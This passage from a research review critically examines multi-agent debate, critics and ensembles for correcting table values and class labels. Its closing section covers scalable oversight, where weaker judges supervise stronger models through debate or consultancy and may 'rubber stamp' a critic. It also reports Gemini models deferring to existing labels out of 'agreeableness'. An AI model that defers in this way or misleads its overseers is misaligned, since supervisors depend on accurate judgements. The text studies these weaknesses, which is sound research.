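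| Case | p_g | p_c | p_r | Wrong items repaired | Right items spoiled | Right at the start | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 490 | 90 | 300 | 700 |
| Unfavourable | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 28 | 240 | 800 | 588 |
| Checks as well as it generates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80 | 160 | 800 | 720 |

The critics in the first two cases are equally accurate. The favourable case resembles error detection, where removing a false alarm needs no new value, so every correct objection leads to a repair. The unfavourable case resembles writing a workflow. Its critic catches 140 of the 200 wrong items but also rejects 240 good ones, and the generator finds the right replacement for only 28 of the 140. The critic would have to judge more than 95% of items correctly for this case to break even.

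In the last case, the model checks its work exactly as accurately as it produced it. If p is that accuracy, the rescued share is p(1 − p) · p_r and the spoiled share is p(1 − p), so accuracy falls unless every repair works.

This result holds even if the model is better at judging right items than wrong ones. A reviewer that approves all 1,000 items judges 800 of them correctly. Each wrong item it catches adds one to that total, and each right item it rejects takes one away. If the total stays at 800, the reviewer has caught as many wrong items as it has rejected right ones, so any failed repair leaves a net loss.

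A cautious reviewer can still do better than the formula suggests. Suppose it catches only 50 of the 200 wrong items but rejects just eight of the 800 right ones. Its overall accuracy is 84.2%, and with that value for p_c, the formula requires about 75% of repairs to work. But the reviewer fixes more errors than it introduces if more than eight of the 50 repairs (16%) work. A useful test would therefore measure missed errors and wrongly rejected items separately, because a single accuracy figure combines them.

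### How well the condition predicts

Parmar and colleagues say that their condition correctly predicts the direction of debate's effect on all nine of their task types. But they mostly rate p_c as "high" or "low" instead of measuring it, and their values for p_r are round estimates. They use "high" both for error detection in the government tables and for matching records, although the two tasks require very different accuracy from the critic. For error detection, p_g is 0.19, so a critic could help even if it judged most items wrongly. For matching records, p_g is 0.98, so the critic would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

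Neither of the two values given for p_c is an independent measurement. The value for error detection, 0.685, is the precision of the debate's final answers, which is part of the result to be predicted. The value for workflows, 0.481, is the share of added operations that were well founded. It describes the critic's suggestions for new steps, not its verdicts on steps the generator had already written. A proper test would give the critic items already known to be right or wrong, count its mistakes, and only then run the debate.

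Many of the effects are also too small to confirm a prediction. Debate did not significantly change scores on any of the four kinds of *MMTU* question. On spotting errors, where the condition predicts a slight benefit, Claude's score rose from 0.82 to 0.84. In a second test with 100 questions, however, an adversarial critic lowered the score by 2 points and a critic with minimal instructions lowered it by 16.

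The wider check covers 19 published comparisons. Parmar and colleagues report "zero false positives" among them, but they also say some predicted benefits did not appear where the generator was already accurate. They assigned the ratings after the experiments' results were known. One of the successes is the gain Du and colleagues reported on school maths, although Huang and colleagues later scored higher by taking a vote over the same number of responses.

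Another successful method, *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023), doesn't use debate. The model that writes a program also writes up to six tests for it, then reflects on the results. The paper reports 91% on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 80% for GPT-4. This supports the view that checkable work is easier to improve, but it counts against the claim that the checker has to be a separate opponent.

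### Code-checked criticism

Parmar and colleagues make that claim on the basis of an experiment in which the critic could write and run Python code on the table. In one version, the generator also had to follow a new rule: accept a criticism only if it cites specific evidence from the data. These are Claude's factual consistency scores for workflows:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One model, no code | 0.814 |
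| One model checks itself with code | 0.801 |
| Critic without code | 0.743 |
| Critic with code | 0.817 |
| Critic with code, generator accepts only evidence-backed criticism | 0.867 |

They argue that the gain must come from combining a separate adversary with evidence, because code alone didn't help a single model and a critic alone did harm. But the best arrangement has both a critic and the rule about evidence, while the self-checking model has neither. The single model never received a similar rule, such as an instruction to change a step only when the output of its code shows a fault.

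With code but without the rule, the critic scored 0.817 and the self-checking model 0.801. The critic's score was practically the same as that of one model without code. The significant improvement appeared only when the rule was added, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the adversary was essential. Testing that would require giving the self-checking model the same code and the same standard of evidence.

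The rule does seem to matter. In the transcripts without code, it cut the share of criticisms that Claude accepted from 95.3% to 60.3% and shortened the workflows from 13.3 steps to 9.4. On its own, though, it wasn't clearly enough to beat a single model. The best pairing of the rule with a text-only critic scored 0.807, against 0.780 for a single model, and with 50 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

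Factual consistency is also an easy measure for a critic that can run code, because one line of Python can list a table's columns. A simple program could reject any step that names a missing column, with no need for a language model. The comparison doesn't include cell accuracy, so it is unclear whether the rise in factual consistency from 0.814 to 0.867 produced cleaner tables.

### Six ways to instruct a critic

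If opposition were the useful ingredient, the most adversarial critic should have been the best at finding errors. Parmar and colleagues tried six sets of instructions, with these changes from a single model's score, in percentage points:

| Critic's instructions | Finding errors | Tables used for finding errors | Workflows | Filling in values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge every claim | +18.5 | 100 | −6.7 | −2.0 |
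| Adversarial language removed | +21.9 | 20 | −7.4 | −3.0 |
| Check the facts | +12.3 | 100 | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| Collaborate constructively | +27.2 | 20 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| Follow a checklist | +12.6 | 100 | +1.2 | −10.5 |
| Minimal instructions | +22.6 | 20 | +1.1 | −6.5 |

The constructive critic did best at finding errors, and it also came first on the *MMTU* questions about spotting them. Its lead in the table is shaky because all three critics tested on 20 tables beat all three tested on 100, and the smaller set may have suited debate better. Still, these results don't suggest that hostility makes a critic better at detecting errors. Removing the adversarial language didn't fix the workflows either, so a polite critic can still make unfounded objections.

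One checklist item tested whether a proposed value already appeared in the table. This can catch invented values in a workflow, but the correct value for an empty cell may not appear anywhere else in the table. On questions about filling empty cells, the check rejected valid answers 66.3% of the time.

### A fresh reader without an opponent

A separate critic is also a fresh reader, since it starts without the conversation in which the generator produced its answer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this difference without telling the reviewer to oppose anything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each received five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

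| Reviewer | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single self-review. The comparison is also imperfect because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English while the others wrote in Korean, and because Song had to exclude one of the three self-review runs, whose records might not have been genuine model output. Starting a fresh session may help a little, but it seems to help far less than debate helped Claude detect errors.

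### Evidence without an opponent

*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) tested one small open model, without a critic, on financial, medical and radiation-monitoring data, giving it progressively more help. With statistical summaries of each table, the model found planted errors with an F1 of 0.307. Adding Python checks raised the F1 to 0.402. An ordinary program with no language model scored 0.561, so much of this work may not need a model's judgement, let alone two models. These scores are averages from three runs on each of three datasets, without significance tests.

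Evidence helped much less with repairing errors than with finding them. With the Python checks, only 2.8% of the repairs matched to planted errors contained the expected value, and no other version got any right. Adding a policy of making only well-supported repairs led the model to make none. Code can show that an age of 430 is impossible, but not whether the person is 43 or 30.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) found a similar gap when models answered questions from faulty tables. Marking the errors had a small and uncertain effect on accuracy, while supplying repaired tables helped models that could use code much more. Under the debate benefit condition, raising p_c isn't enough when p_r stays low.

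Providing a few examples of correct data can raise both. In *TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), people correct a small sample of rows. Language models then write a repair program, run it on the sample, study its mistakes and revise it. Several model instances divide up the diagnosis, planning, coding and review, but none has to argue against another. The system checks each program's output against the corrected rows to determine whether the program is safe and which version to keep.

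The system learnt from 150 rows of a 200,000-row tax table that whole-number tax rates should not end in ".0" and postcodes should not start with zeros. The resulting program changes a cell only if it exactly matches one of these error patterns. It repaired 118,150 cells, 97.6% of the incorrect ones, and changed no correct cells.

Across six datasets, the system averaged an F1 of 0.91 and almost never changed a correct cell. A single prompt that asked for the whole program averaged 0.77, even though it included the summaries and the corrected examples. Always using the latest program instead of the best one lowered the system's average to 0.85, because later revisions sometimes undid earlier gains.

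Wang and colleagues also tested IterClean, which the survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) describes as using one model to find errors, verify its own findings and repair them. It scored 0.95 and 0.75 on two of the datasets but no more than 0.08 on the other four. The test doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking, because IterClean had only five corrected rows to learn from and ran on a smaller model than the one that wrote the repair programs. It did beat the program-writing system on hospital records, 0.95 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that addresses and identifiers in such records need evidence from outside the table.

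## Correcting class labels

A wrong class label is easier to correct than a wrong table cell because the right value must be one of a few known options. If there are only two classes, a reviewer who correctly rejects a label also knows the right one. The debate benefit condition then requires only that the reviewer be right more often than the existing labels are.

### Self-refinement against a trained classifier

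Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, compared two ways of improving labels that a language model had produced. In one, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 refined its own labels. The other used a trained classifier in place of self-review:

1. A language model sorts unlabelled items into a "positive" pile and a "negative" pile. Both piles contain mistakes.
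2. A classifier learns from the two piles, treating each as a mixture of positives and negatives.
3. The classifier sorts all the items again into two cleaner piles, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

The second step works because the piles contain different shares of true positives. Suppose the shares are 80% in the first pile and 30% in the second, and some word appears in 50% of the first pile and 25% of the second. If x is how often the word appears in truly positive items and y how often it appears in truly negative ones, then

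0.8x + 0.2y = 0.50 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.25,

which gives x = 0.60 and y = 0.10. The word is six times as common in positive items, and we can work this out without knowing which items are positive.

A classifier's training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is also an average over items, so the same algebra applies to it. If the piles have positive shares θ₁ and θ₂ and some quantity averages a in the first pile and b in the second, its average over the true positives is

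[(1 − θ₂)a − (1 − θ₁)b] / (θ₁ − θ₂).

If the two shares were equal, the denominator would be zero and the piles would contain no information about the classes. The subtraction in the numerator also lets a flexible classifier push the estimated loss below zero by memorising items, so Asano and colleagues used a "robust" version of the method that corrects for this.

The method requires the two shares, which one version took as exact values and another estimated from 50 labelled examples. If 25 of those examples came from each pile, the estimate of an 80% share would have a standard error of eight percentage points, so 50 labels give only a rough estimate of the mixture.

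Asano and colleagues plotted accuracy on three difficult tasks. It ranged from roughly 70% to 90% for sentiment in texts about the coronavirus, 60% to 85% for green technology patents, and 55% to 80% for protein structures. The classifier did better than self-refinement by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and it improved with only 50 labels even in domains where DeepSeek-R1's self-refinement lowered accuracy.

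The winning method uses a classifier and doesn't generate arguments against labels. Asano and colleagues attribute self-refinement's failure to the model's biases, overconfidence and lack of domain knowledge. The classifier gets around these problems by pooling evidence. It learns from how the proteins the model labeled "positive" differ as a group from those it labeled "negative", a difference the model can't detect when it reviews one protein at a time.

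The comparison isn't quite even, since the 50 labels are outside information. The algebra also depends on the positives mislabeled as negative resembling those labeled correctly. If a language model misreads every sarcastic post, it will label all the sarcastic positives as negative, and the classifier may learn to repeat the mistake.

### The existing label as a second anchor

In these tests, the language model produced the labels itself. A model cleaning somebody else's dataset usually sees an existing label, which is a second anchor besides its own first answer. If that first answer follows the existing label, the two can reinforce each other and make the model less likely to change the label in a later self-review.

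In *Adjudicator*, the Google researchers You and Paul (2025) asked Gemini models to find wrong categories in a list of products. With neutral prompts, the models caught none of the errors. The researchers attributed this to "agreeableness". The models found errors only after being told to act as sceptical auditors and give no label the benefit of the doubt.

This differs from the bias that Kumaran and colleagues measured, which disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. A dataset label is always somebody else's answer, and Gemini still accepted it. However, You and Paul didn't ask the models to choose a category without seeing the existing one, so some of the failure may come from a poor understanding of the shop's categories rather than deference.

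It is also reasonable for a model to defer somewhat to existing labels. Suppose 90% of a dataset's labels are right and a model that hasn't seen them is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree on a two-class item, the odds in favour of the existing label are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, which is a 69% chance that it is right. Always keeping the existing label would therefore be more accurate than always overruling it, but would correct no errors. A sceptical prompt makes the model overrule more labels, which helps only if the model can tell the wrong 31% from the rest.

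### A council that sees the true label

Adjudicator uses three instances of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Policy Expert looks for a mismatch between the product's title and its category, and the Pattern Detector looks for improbable pairings. The Data Analyst receives a distance from a knowledge graph, here a tree of the shop's categories. The distance counts the steps from two categories up to their nearest shared ancestor. Each instance votes on whether the label is wrong without reading the others' votes. You and Paul call this a debate, but it is closer to an ensemble with assigned roles.

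They tested the system on 1,000 products from AlleNoise, an online shopping dataset, half of them mislabeled. The last row below is calculated from their counts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 25 |
| Three instances, no graph | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 99 |
| Three instances with graph | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 94 |
| Graph distance above zero, no model | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |

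The graph leaks the answer, so the F1 of 0.99 doesn't measure error detection. The published code calculates the distance between the existing category and the true one, which is zero when the label is right and nearly always above zero when it is wrong. For example, a set of steering wheel end weights was labeled "Shifters". The system compared that label with the correct category, "Handlebar tips and weights", and reported an error. The Data Analyst's prompt also contained the correct category in words, while neither the single model nor the version without the graph was given it.

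A one-line rule that flags every distance above zero would catch 485 of the 500 errors with no false alarms. The language models caught three of the remaining 15. You and Paul describe the result as an upper bound given a clean category tree, but it also requires knowing each product's true category, which would make error detection unnecessary.

The comparison between the single model and the council without the graph is also flawed. It can't show whether having several instances vote helps, because the Data Analyst alone decides the council's verdict. The Data Analyst's vote is worth 2 points, the Policy Expert's 1 and the Pattern Detector's 0.5, and the system flags a label at 2 points. The Data Analyst can therefore flag a label alone, while the other two together reach only 1.5. In the version without the graph, the code gives the Data Analyst only the category, not the product, so that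 version's F1 of 0.59 may reflect vague categories that attract many wrong labels.

Both scores would also be worse on the full dataset, where about 15% of labels are wrong. At the same rates, the council without the graph would find about 68 of the 150 errors in every 1,000 labels and wrongly flag about as many correct ones. The single model would find 57 errors and wrongly flag about 166 correct labels.

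The council took about four times as long as the single model, although the code's built-in pauses account for some of the difference. You and Paul did not test self-refinement. Adjudicator only flags labels and doesn't propose new ones, so its scores don't measure label correction.

Legitimate evidence could come from records that don't contain the answer. In a simulated example about software bugs, one instance saw that colleagues had overturned 45% of a junior reviewer's decisions but only 5% of the decisions of the senior developer who was appealing. These overturn rates would be available before anyone knew who was right.

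### Agents that start from opposite stances

*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, which is a debate in the full sense. It judges whether a passage supports a known answer to a search query. Researchers use such judgements to score search engines, but people can read only a few of the millions of passages in a collection. The scoring treats unread passages as irrelevant. This default produces most of the wrong labels, and an engine loses credit when it finds a good passage that nobody has read.

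The procedure has three stages:

1. One copy of Llama-3.3-70B starts from the stance that the passage is relevant, and another from the stance that it isn't.
2. In each round, both copies respond to the opposing position, quote evidence from the passage and give a label. Either may change sides. In the first round they see only the two opening stances, and in the second they also read each other's reasoning.
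3. If they agree, their shared label stands. If they still disagree after two rounds, three crowd workers read the debate and vote.

Experts labelled 212 of the 700 passages relevant and 488 irrelevant. Ban and colleagues scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on relevant passages and its accuracy on irrelevant ones. For methods that send only some passages to people, the scores cover only the passages labelled automatically.

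| Method | Irrelevant passages right | Relevant passages right | Balanced accuracy | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LARA, few referrals | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| LARA, many referrals | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Crowd workers only | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |
| DREAM | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |

LARA, an earlier method that sends passages to people when a single model's confidence is low, had to refer half the passages to match DREAM's accuracy. DREAM scored 95.1% including the referred passages. If the results are independent samples, DREAM's lead over crowd workers is only slightly larger than its standard error.

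DREAM's 21-point lead over the single judge is too large to be chance, but much of it may have nothing to do with debate. The judge was told not to explain its answers, while the debaters were given detailed guidelines and had to quote evidence and write out their reasoning. A version in which another Llama instance settled disagreements scored 90.0% after one round, 93.3% after two and 93.2% after three. So 16 of the 19 points it gained over the single judge came before either debater had read the other's reasoning. The instance that settled disagreements had read both sides, though, which may have helped with the hardest passages. Testing a single judge with the same guidelines and room to reason would show how much of the gain needs a second view. Ban and colleagues didn't test that, self-refinement or a vote over repeated answers.

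The two copies also abandoned their opening stances easily. In the large run described below, they agreed on about 90% of passages after one round, so one of them had already dropped its assigned position. Swapping the stances changed only 22 of 676 agreed labels. In practice, the first round mainly checks whether the model reaches the same label under two opposite suggestions.

Adding debaters or mixing different models didn't help. Four Llama copies scored 94.3% and sent 11.2% of passages to people. A Llama and Qwen pair scored 92.3% or 93.7%, depending on which model started from which stance, because Qwen was the weaker judge. When the copies debated passages they had already agreed on for further rounds, the share of wrong agreements fell from 5.0% to 3.9% after the second round and then rose to 5.1%.

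DREAM's model calls cost $0.00047 per passage, about seven times as much as the single judge's, and took 8.6 seconds instead of 1.3. Running the debaters in parallel halved the time. Ban and colleagues put the cost of crowd workers at $0.10 per passage and conclude that DREAM is 200 times cheaper. That figure leaves out the cost of the people who handle the unresolved passages. If they also cost $0.10 per passage, DREAM is closer to 25 times cheaper.

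### The 29,824 missing passages

Ban and colleagues then applied DREAM to seven search datasets. They collected the top ten results from 25 search systems for 3,657 queries and used three language models to discard obvious mismatches, which left 116,622 passages to judge. The debaters never agreed on 4,056 of them, and crowd workers settled those for about $506. The process found 29,824 relevant passages that the datasets had missed, more than four times the 6,976 already marked as relevant.

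Filling these gaps raised the score of every search system, but by different amounts. Under the new labels, BM25, an old keyword-based method, found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 65% of queries, up 23 percentage points. Arctic, a newer system, did so for 87%, up 11 points. Twenty of the 25 systems changed rank, so the old labels had affected the systems' ranking as well as their scores.

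Some of the new labels must be wrong too. On the expert-labelled test, DREAM's error rates imply that it marked about 209 of the 212 relevant passages as relevant, but also about 40 of the 488 irrelevant ones, so about one in six of its "relevant" labels was wrong. Another of Ban and colleagues' tables implies a higher share, because it lists 269 "relevant" labels in a test that contained only 212 relevant passages. If one in six also holds for the large run, around 5,000 of the 29,824 additions are mistakes. The benchmark is probably still much better than before, since the old rule had wrongly marked the other roughly 25,000 as irrelevant.

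Sending people only the passages on which the two copies disagree also misses some errors. Only about 25 of the 700 test passages went to people, while around 40 wrong labels passed because both copies made the same mistake.

### A debater for each label

*Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) describes MAD-ACC, a system whose debaters must keep to their assigned positions. It labels parts of student essays as main claims, supporting claims, or premises, which give evidence for another statement. A "manager" instance estimates the probability of each label, and the system randomly assigns the two most probable labels to a proponent and an opponent. Each debater speaks twice, and then a judge chooses a label. The manager and debaters run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge runs on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

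In one essay about student housing, the manager labelled the statement "an apartment is more expensive" a premise because it sounds like a fact. The opponent pointed out that the next sentences dispute it, so it is the point under discussion. The judge agreed and labelled it a claim.

The test covered 1,266 statements from 80 essays. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

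| Method | Macro F1 | F1 on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct answer | 78.5% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, chain of thought | 79.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the judge's rules | 84.9% | 72.5% |
| MAD-ACC | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 89.5% | – |

The stronger model and the written rules account for most of the improvement, and debate adds 0.8 points. Baba and Chudziak report no significance test for that difference. They acknowledge that debate uses more tokens but don't say how many. Debate takes six model calls per statement, compared with one for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. They didn't test a vote over several answers from Pro.

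They motivate the system with the opposing-view explanation, but their experiment can't support it because it compares debate with answering once and has no baseline in which a model reviews its own answer.

A follow-up, *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026), uses the same arrangement to decide whether one statement supports another, attacks it or has no link to it. Debating all 2,407 pairs corrected 249 of the manager's labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. Macro F1 was 0.561, compared with 0.562 for the manager alone and 0.578 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

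Debating only the 332 pairs where the manager's confidence was 0.70 or lower corrected 84 labels, made 48 correct labels wrong, and raised macro F1 to 0.585. If the outcomes on those pairs were the same in both runs, debating the other 2,075 pairs corrected 165 labels and made 188 wrong. The manager was usually right about those 2,075 pairs, but a debater assigned the other label could still make a plausible case for it.

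The selective version also cut the number of debates by 86%, but its lead over Pro is fragile. Baba and Chudziak chose the 0.70 threshold after comparing results on the test pairs. At 0.75, the system debated 48% of pairs and scored only 0.571. Only 42 pairs belonged to the "attack" class, which counts for a third of the macro score, so a few changed labels could erase the lead.

### An ensemble that never sees the existing label

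DREAM and MAD-ACC also avoid the second anchor, since neither shows its debaters an existing human label. An ensemble can also label items without seeing the existing label, and it needs no debate. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models label each item under four prompts. They averaged the probabilities and flagged a possible error when the ensemble was confident in a label that differed from the one in the dataset.

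They tried this on four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another, using 160 items from each. Two of the researchers then re-examined every disputed label without seeing either the original label or the ensemble's. The last two columns below show what would happen if every disputed label were replaced with the ensemble's, assuming the undisputed labels are right.

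| Dataset | Labels disputed | Labels found wrong | Right at the start | Right after overruling all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 78.8% | 86.8% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 93.8% | 83.7% |

The ensemble found many real errors, but trusting it completely would have damaged three of the four datasets. Its confidence helps separate good corrections from bad ones. When it was more than 95% confident in a different label, over two thirds of the original labels were wrong.

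Nahum and colleagues also used the ensemble to clean training data. Switching or removing labels that conflicted with its confident predictions improved a smaller model trained on the data by up to 4%. At high confidence, switching worked better than removing, probably because it kept more examples. Switching the same number of labels at random gave no benefit, so the gain depended on which labels were switched.

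Larger ensembles detected errors better and gave more stable results. Nahum and colleagues estimate that model labels cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as human ones. They name self-refinement and debate as possible improvements but test neither, so their study doesn't show whether an exchange between the models would find more errors than averaging their answers.

After the corrections, GPT-4's score for separating consistent from inconsistent texts rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which the researchers take as a sign that language models are better than reported. But some of this improvement comes from the way they looked for errors. They rechecked only labels that the ensemble, which included GPT-4, disputed, so every correction moved a label towards the ensemble's answer. Errors that the ensemble shared with the dataset remained.

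### Errors and ambiguous items

A disputed label isn't necessarily wrong. "Not cheap, but it works" could reasonably count as a positive or a neutral review. If careful people who follow the same guidelines still choose different labels, changing one of those labels to another doesn't correct an error. The change still raises or lowers the accuracy score, depending on which label is in the answer key.

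The two researchers who rechecked the disputed labels agreed on only 75.7% of them at first, but on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Most of the initial disagreement therefore came from oversights or different readings of the guidelines, which discussion could settle. The remaining 6.8% are more likely to be ambiguous. For a separate set of summaries rated from 1 to 5, Nahum and colleagues treated a rating as a possible error only if it differed from the ensemble's by more than one point, which allows for ordinary differences in judgement.

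Debate makes ambiguity harder to see when the procedure must end with one label. MAD-ACC's judge has to pick a winner even when both debaters have a good case. DREAM can pass unresolved disagreements to people, but their majority vote also reduces each one to a single label.

Reading the debate's arguments may help people judge the passages it leaves unresolved. Crowd workers judging DREAM's unresolved passages had a balanced accuracy of 87.3% without the arguments and 92.0% with them. They also agreed with one another more often when they saw the arguments. However, the experts who wrote the answer key had also read model-written reasons for and against each label, so similar arguments may have influenced both groups.

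## Labels used to reward and train models

In reinforcement learning, a person or a program labels a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that was rewarded. A wrong reward can do more harm than a wrong entry in a table, because the model may learn to repeat the mistake. Developers can test code that a model writes, but an essay or an experimental design needs a judge, who may be less capable than the model. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

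In debate, stronger models argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict becomes the reward. Debate should therefore be compared mainly with the same judge working with less help, rather than with a vote over several answers.

### One adviser or two

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* traces this baseline to experiments at New York University with human debaters, where judges did better with debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had two possible answers. The judge could not read the story, but the advisers could read it and quote from it, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

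| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposed advisers | 76% | 88% |

In consultancy, Khan and colleagues told the single adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. That makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. When they selected the most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The right answer was also easier for debaters to defend than the wrong one. This advantage may not carry over to one-sided persuasion of people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if their listeners started with little confidence.

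The result depends heavily on hiding the story from the judge. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so most of the unaided judge's errors came from missing information, some of which the debaters' quotes supplied. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. In one of their tests, the quotes alone helped the judge more than the quotes and arguments together.

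*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and either it or one of three weaker models judged. Debate again beat consultancy. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked even better.

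When nothing was hidden from the judge, as in maths and logic, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. It made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. The judge's logical errors caused 11 of the mistakes, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly.

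They also let the adviser choose its side, which is closer to how a model would behave in training. On text questions with nothing hidden, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 84% instead of 50%. Judges were about as easily convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent helped them catch more wrong choices but also made them reject more right ones. On these questions, the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge but made weaker judges less accurate.

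### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and assigned no sides at all. Their protocol has four steps:

1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A critic running on the same model reads the solution, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
3. Both make two more rounds of speeches, but neither can change its position.
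4. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the whole exchange, labels the solution right or wrong.

They tested this on 976 competitive programming problems and on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They used hidden tests and known solutions to determine which answers were correct. In one baseline the judge saw only the solution, and in consultancy it also saw the generator's defence. In another condition the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

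The table shows the share of labels that were correct, calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report. The last column shows how often the critic's own verdict was correct.

| Generator and critic / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
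| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 11 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the first three, it helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs in consultancy and 33% in debate. If every accepted program earned a reward, about 19% of the rewarded programs would be wrong with consultancy and 11% with debate.

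One programming problem, which asked for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, shows how a critic can help. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The generator's program accepted any total from n upwards. Working alone, the judge checked the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a small case of its own and rejected the program.

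This result was much better than one from February 2026, when Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a solution to a coding task, the judge accepted 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 39% in consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. Elasky and Nakasako attributed debate's poor results to credulous judges.

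In the May paper, Elasky and colleagues instead blamed faulty tests. They had found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task asked for all the dates in a range, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test only passed programs that returned nine. A judge that accepted a program returning ten was therefore marked wrong. They have since abandoned the format with two solutions, so it's unclear how much of the earlier failure each explanation accounts for.

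### What the judge has to do

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must classify solutions more accurately than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them. The gpt-oss critic failed the first condition because it was less accurate than the unaided judge, and the smaller Qwen critic had almost no advantage over its judge.

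Claude Opus reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict to measure the second condition. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of these cases when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases in consultancy but only 31% in debate. In one case, its critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

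The experiment can't show whether the judge's checking matters separately, because it had only five pairings and both conditions held or failed together in each. The last column of the table suggests that the checking may not matter much, since the judge's labels in the successful pairings were about as accurate as the critic's own verdicts. Using those verdicts as the labels would have worked about as well. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a rewritten account from June 2026, Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although the questions that critics get wrong are probably harder.

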